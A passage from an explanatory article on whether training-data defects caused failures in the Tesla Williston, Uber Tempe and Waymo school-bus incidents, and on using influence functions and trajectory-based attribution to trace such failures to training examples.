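1. The failed input, meaning the camera, lidar and radar recordings from the seconds before the crash.
2. The exact model version in the car, so that engineers can run it on the recordings and reproduce the miss.
3. The relevant training examples, in this case the images of people on scooters and their labels.
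4. A model retrained in the same way with the missing boxes added, which detects the person in the same recordings.

One retrained model is not enough to show that correcting the labels made the difference, because chance also affects what a model learns. Suppose that 40% of models trained on the original labels would detect this person. If the correction had no effect, a single model trained on the corrected labels would still have a 40% chance of detecting the person, but the probability that five such models all would is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Engineers would also have to train several models on the original labels to estimate the 40% figure.

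This test applies only if perception failed. If the software detected the person and the car still did not brake, the fault lies in a later stage. That stage may contain learned models with their own training data, but better bounding boxes around people on scooters would not have helped.

### Williston, 2016

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove into the side of a truck's trailer near Williston, Florida, with Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, on. The Tesla's driver died. The truck was turning left across the road, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). Habib found in *Investigation PE 16-007* that the automatic emergency braking neither warned the driver nor slowed the car.

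Tesla and its supplier explained the failure differently. According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, Tesla wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white trailer against a bright sky. Mobileye, which supplied the camera's image-recognition chip, said that emergency braking systems of that generation were meant to prevent rear-end collisions, not to react to vehicles crossing the road. It planned to add detection of vehicles turning across the car's path starting in 2018.

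The NTSB agreed with Mobileye, finding that the system "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck", as quoted in ISHN's *Driver errors, overreliance on automation, led to fatal Tesla crash*. The board gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It also criticised Tesla's design for letting the driver disengage for long periods.

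The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls, investigated separately. Its crash investigator found that the driver-assistance systems were functional and could not identify any anomaly in their performance. The agency closed its wider investigation without identifying a defect trend, but said it had not concluded that no defect existed.

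NHTSA's closing report also comes closer than the other records to naming a training dataset. According to the report, the camera's chip classified vehicles using a large dataset of rear views, in which the side of a trailer would not have been a true target. Whether this gap in coverage was a defect depends on the specification. Rear views were the right data for a system meant to prevent rear-end collisions, but they were not enough for a car whose driver could switch on Autopilot on a highway with crossing traffic.

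The agencies did not test whether different data would have prevented the crash. Engineers could have retrained the camera model with side views of trailers and tested it on a recording of the approach. If the retrained model had still missed the trailer, Tesla's explanation about the bright sky would have been more plausible. Even if the camera model had detected the trailer, the car might not have braked, because the radar, according to NHTSA, was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car.

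A similar crash happened in July 2023 in Warrenton, Virginia, where a Tesla Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across a rural highway. NHTSA reviewed it as part of a later investigation of Autopilot that focused on the drivers. In 59 of 109 incidents, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. In 82% of 135 incidents, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash. Because the two cars had different hardware and software, the similarity between the crashes is weak evidence that their training data had the same gap.

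### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road away from any crossing. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving into the car's path.

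The car was travelling at about 70 km/h and was more than 100 metres away when its sensors first detected her. The earlier braking formula gives a stopping distance of about 27 metres at a deceleration of 7 m/s². The car could therefore have stopped in time even without recognising her as a pedestrian, if the software had tracked her as an unknown object moving into its lane.

Several of Uber's design decisions contributed to the crash. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, and a rule intended to prevent false alarms then suppressed hard braking for one second. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate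 safety procedures among the contributing factors.

The changes of class are a perception failure that a defect in the training data could have caused. The definition of a pedestrian quoted earlier includes someone pushing a bicycle, but annotators without such a rule might have labelled some of these people as pedestrians and others as cyclists. The training images may also have shown few people pushing bicycles. The NTSB did not report examining the training data, so both explanations are guesses.

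Uber carried out part of the test described above by running revised software on the sensor recordings from the crash. It told the NTSB that the new version would have classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the impact and started braking about half a second later. However, Uber had changed several parts of the software, including how it predicts paths, so although the result shows that better software could have prevented the crash, it doesn't show that better data was needed.

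### Waymo and school buses

In all US states, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly broke this rule in Austin and Atlanta in 2025. After media reports, the regulator NHTSA opened an evaluation in October, listed as *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus then drove on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes a failure to act correctly on what the cars had perceived. The software concluded that the cars were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo traced this to a software release of 20 August, which changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions.

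A better bus detector would not have fixed this behaviour. Training data could still have contributed if the new prediction method was a learned model, but Waymo did not say whether it was. Waymo also left the recall form's separate field for the cause blank.

The filing probably covers only some of the violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, all for events between 25 September and 14 November. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, including some after the recall, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January.

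At least two incidents have other explanations:

- In Atlanta, a car passed a bus while students were getting off. Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible, as reported in NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. If so, better training labels would not have made them visible.
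- In Austin on 12 January 2026, a car stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from a preliminary report, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

The second case is hard to classify. The car correctly stopped, and a person gave it the wrong answer. But it would not have needed an answer if its perception software had recognized the flashing lights with high confidence, and more training images of such lights might have made that possible. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

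The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Waymo collected data on the Austin district's school buses in December 2025, apparently to help its cars recognise and respond to the buses' signals. Waymo confirmed to FOX 7 Austin that it had recorded various light patterns and conditions with the district and was "reviewing these learnings". It could have done this because it suspected a gap in its training data or because it wanted to test existing software. In its statement, Waymo did not mention retraining a model on the recordings.

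The evidence on whether the recall worked is mixed. The district had issued 25 tickets by March 2026, only one more than in mid-January. On 6 November 2026, however, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the new software on 17 November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the filing and news reports.

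These statements are compatible, since the later incidents could have happened between November and March. The fix could have had an effect even if most incidents came after it, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo replaced it, and the period since then is much longer. The lack of citations since March does not prove that the extra data helped, because Waymo could also have changed its planning software or retrained its remote assistants, and schools were on holiday for part of that time.

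Travis Pickford, the assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune that about 98% of drivers ticketed for passing a school bus in the first semester did not get a second ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a fleet encounters far more school buses than one person does. But a ticket does not retrain a model, and every car in the fleet runs the same software, so all of them can repeat an error until the company changes that software.

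### Estimating the influence of one training example

Retraining a model to test one suspected defect takes a lot of computation, and an engineer who doesn't suspect a particular defect would have to repeat it for every example in the dataset. Data attribution methods try to estimate from a single trained model which training examples contributed most to a given prediction. The best-known method uses influence functions, a statistical technique that Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017.

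Let z be a training example, t the failed test case and L the loss. The influence of z on t is

I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) measures how the loss on z changes with each of the network's parameters, and so how strongly z affects them during training. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss over the whole training set, and it measures how strongly that set as a whole resists changes to the parameters. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse of H gives an estimate of how z shifts the parameters. The gradient ∇L(t) then converts that shift into a change in the loss on the failed case. If I is positive, the training example made the failure worse. Removing it from a dataset of n examples changes the loss on t by about −I/n.

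A model with a single parameter θ shows how this works. Suppose 100 training regions all show pedestrians who look alike, and annotators boxed only 60 of them. With the squared loss ½(θ − y)², where y is 1 for a labelled pedestrian and 0 for an unlabelled one, the model gives every such region a score of θ = 0.6, and H is 1. The gradient is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 for a new pedestrian and 0.6 for an unlabelled one in the training set. The influence is therefore

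I = −(−0.4)(0.6) = 0.24

so removing one unlabelled pedestrian should lower the loss by 0.0024. Retraining without that pedestrian gives almost exactly the same result. Adding the missing box, which changes y from 0 to 1, should lower the loss by 0.004, and retraining again nearly confirms this.

The influence-function estimate fails for large groups of examples. For all 40 unlabelled pedestrians together, it predicts that the loss would drop by 0.096, although the loss was only 0.08. This is a serious limitation because data defects that matter for safety usually involve many examples. Influence functions also cannot score examples that are missing from the training data, such as images of the side of a trailer.

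### How accurate the estimates are

The formula assumes that training has reached a single best solution, a condition that deep networks do not satisfy. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, explain that engineers usually stop training before it has converged, and that the Hessian H may then have no usable inverse. Engineers commonly replace H with a simplified matrix G and add a small constant λ to its diagonal, which makes the inverse exist but changes the influence estimate.

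Network size is another obstacle. A network with 10 million parameters has a Hessian with 100 trillion entries, so nobody computes the matrix in full. LiSSA approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient step by step, often over thousands of steps, while EK-FAC splits the matrix into smaller pieces, layer by layer. Zhu and Cangelosi also cite earlier studies in which influence estimates for neural networks differed from the results of retraining.

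Newer methods of estimating a training example's effect follow the sequence of training updates instead of assuming that training has reached a final solution. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested two of them. One was an existing method that assumes a simpler training algorithm than AdamW, the one most developers use. The other was their own method, which accounts for AdamW. To find an example's true effect, they removed it from one update, repeated the rest of the training and measured the change in loss. They then measured how well each method's ranking of examples correlated with the ranking by true effect.

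| Model | Learning rate | Existing method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 (language model) | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 (language model) | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
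| Llama 3.2-1B (language model) | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B (language model) | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The new method was better in every case, but its accuracy depended heavily on the learning rate. Higher learning rates make the estimates worse because the method uses a linear approximation of each training step's effect, and the errors from larger steps add up over the rest of training. For the convolutional network, which is the closest of these models to a camera-based detector, the estimated ranking at the highest learning rate was almost unrelated to the true one.

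Deng and colleagues measured the effect of leaving an example out of one update and kept the rest of the training run the same. An accident investigator would face a harder question, because a detector normally trains on each image many times, and retraining it from a new random seed might change the prediction more than removing any single image would.

### Tracing control failures to faulty demonstrations

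*IF-CPS*, by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), uses influence functions to trace unsafe behaviour, rather than wrong predictions, to training data. The researchers trained small networks to control six simulated systems, such as a pendulum, a quadrotor drone and a building's heating, by imitating 100 expert demonstrations. They had deliberately corrupted 5% to 20% of the demonstrations, and when a controller failed, they tried to identify the corrupted ones.

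One version of their method replaces the formula's prediction loss on the failed case with a penalty for exceeding a safety limit, such as a maximum temperature. Another gives more weight to moments when a small error would grow as the system moves. The combined method separated faulty from sound demonstrations better than ordinary influence functions in 18 of 24 comparisons, tied in 2 and did worse in 4. With 10% faulty demonstrations in the heating system, its AUC was 0.92, while ordinary influence functions did no better than chance (0.50).

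The researchers also retrained controllers without the demonstrations that the method ranked worst. In the pole-balancing task, the new controller performed almost as well as the expert. This comes close to a full test of whether the data caused the failure, because the researchers knew the failure, had the model and the examples, and retrained a controller that no longer failed.

The results are less encouraging for cars because each controller had only two layers and took in at most eight numbers, not images. Some of the drone results also varied widely between the three random seeds. The faults were added on purpose, and earlier evidence on label-checking tools suggests that real errors are harder to find. A comparable study for driving would start with a detector that misses a particular pedestrian, use influence scores to find suspect labels, correct them and retrain the detector.

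### Why public records rarely allow the test

Outsiders can sometimes learn what a car's software reported before a crash, as in Tempe, but they almost never get the model and its training data. Both are valuable to the company, and in Williston they belonged to a supplier rather than the carmaker. According to Bot Mutiny, NHTSA even marked the total number of school-bus incidents in its November 2026 filing as confidential.

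Investigators also have little reason to ask for training data. The NTSB looks for a probable cause and recommends ways to prevent similar accidents. In Tempe, it could recommend better supervision of test drivers without knowing how Uber labelled bicycles. NHTSA has to decide whether a vehicle has a safety defect and whether the remedy works. A manufacturer can satisfy the agency with new software, without working out whether the old labels were at fault.

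Remedies usually contain several changes, which makes the cause even harder to identify afterwards. Waymo's recall software corrected the decision to move out of the bus's way and also included what Waymo called "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses. If violations had stopped after the update, nobody outside Waymo could have known which change was responsible.

None of the three cases shows that a training-data defect caused the failure, but the investigations were not designed to find one, so they do not rule it out either. To get a better answer without making a dataset public, a regulator could require the company to retrain the model with and without the suspected defect, run both versions on the recordings of the incident, and submit the results in confidence.
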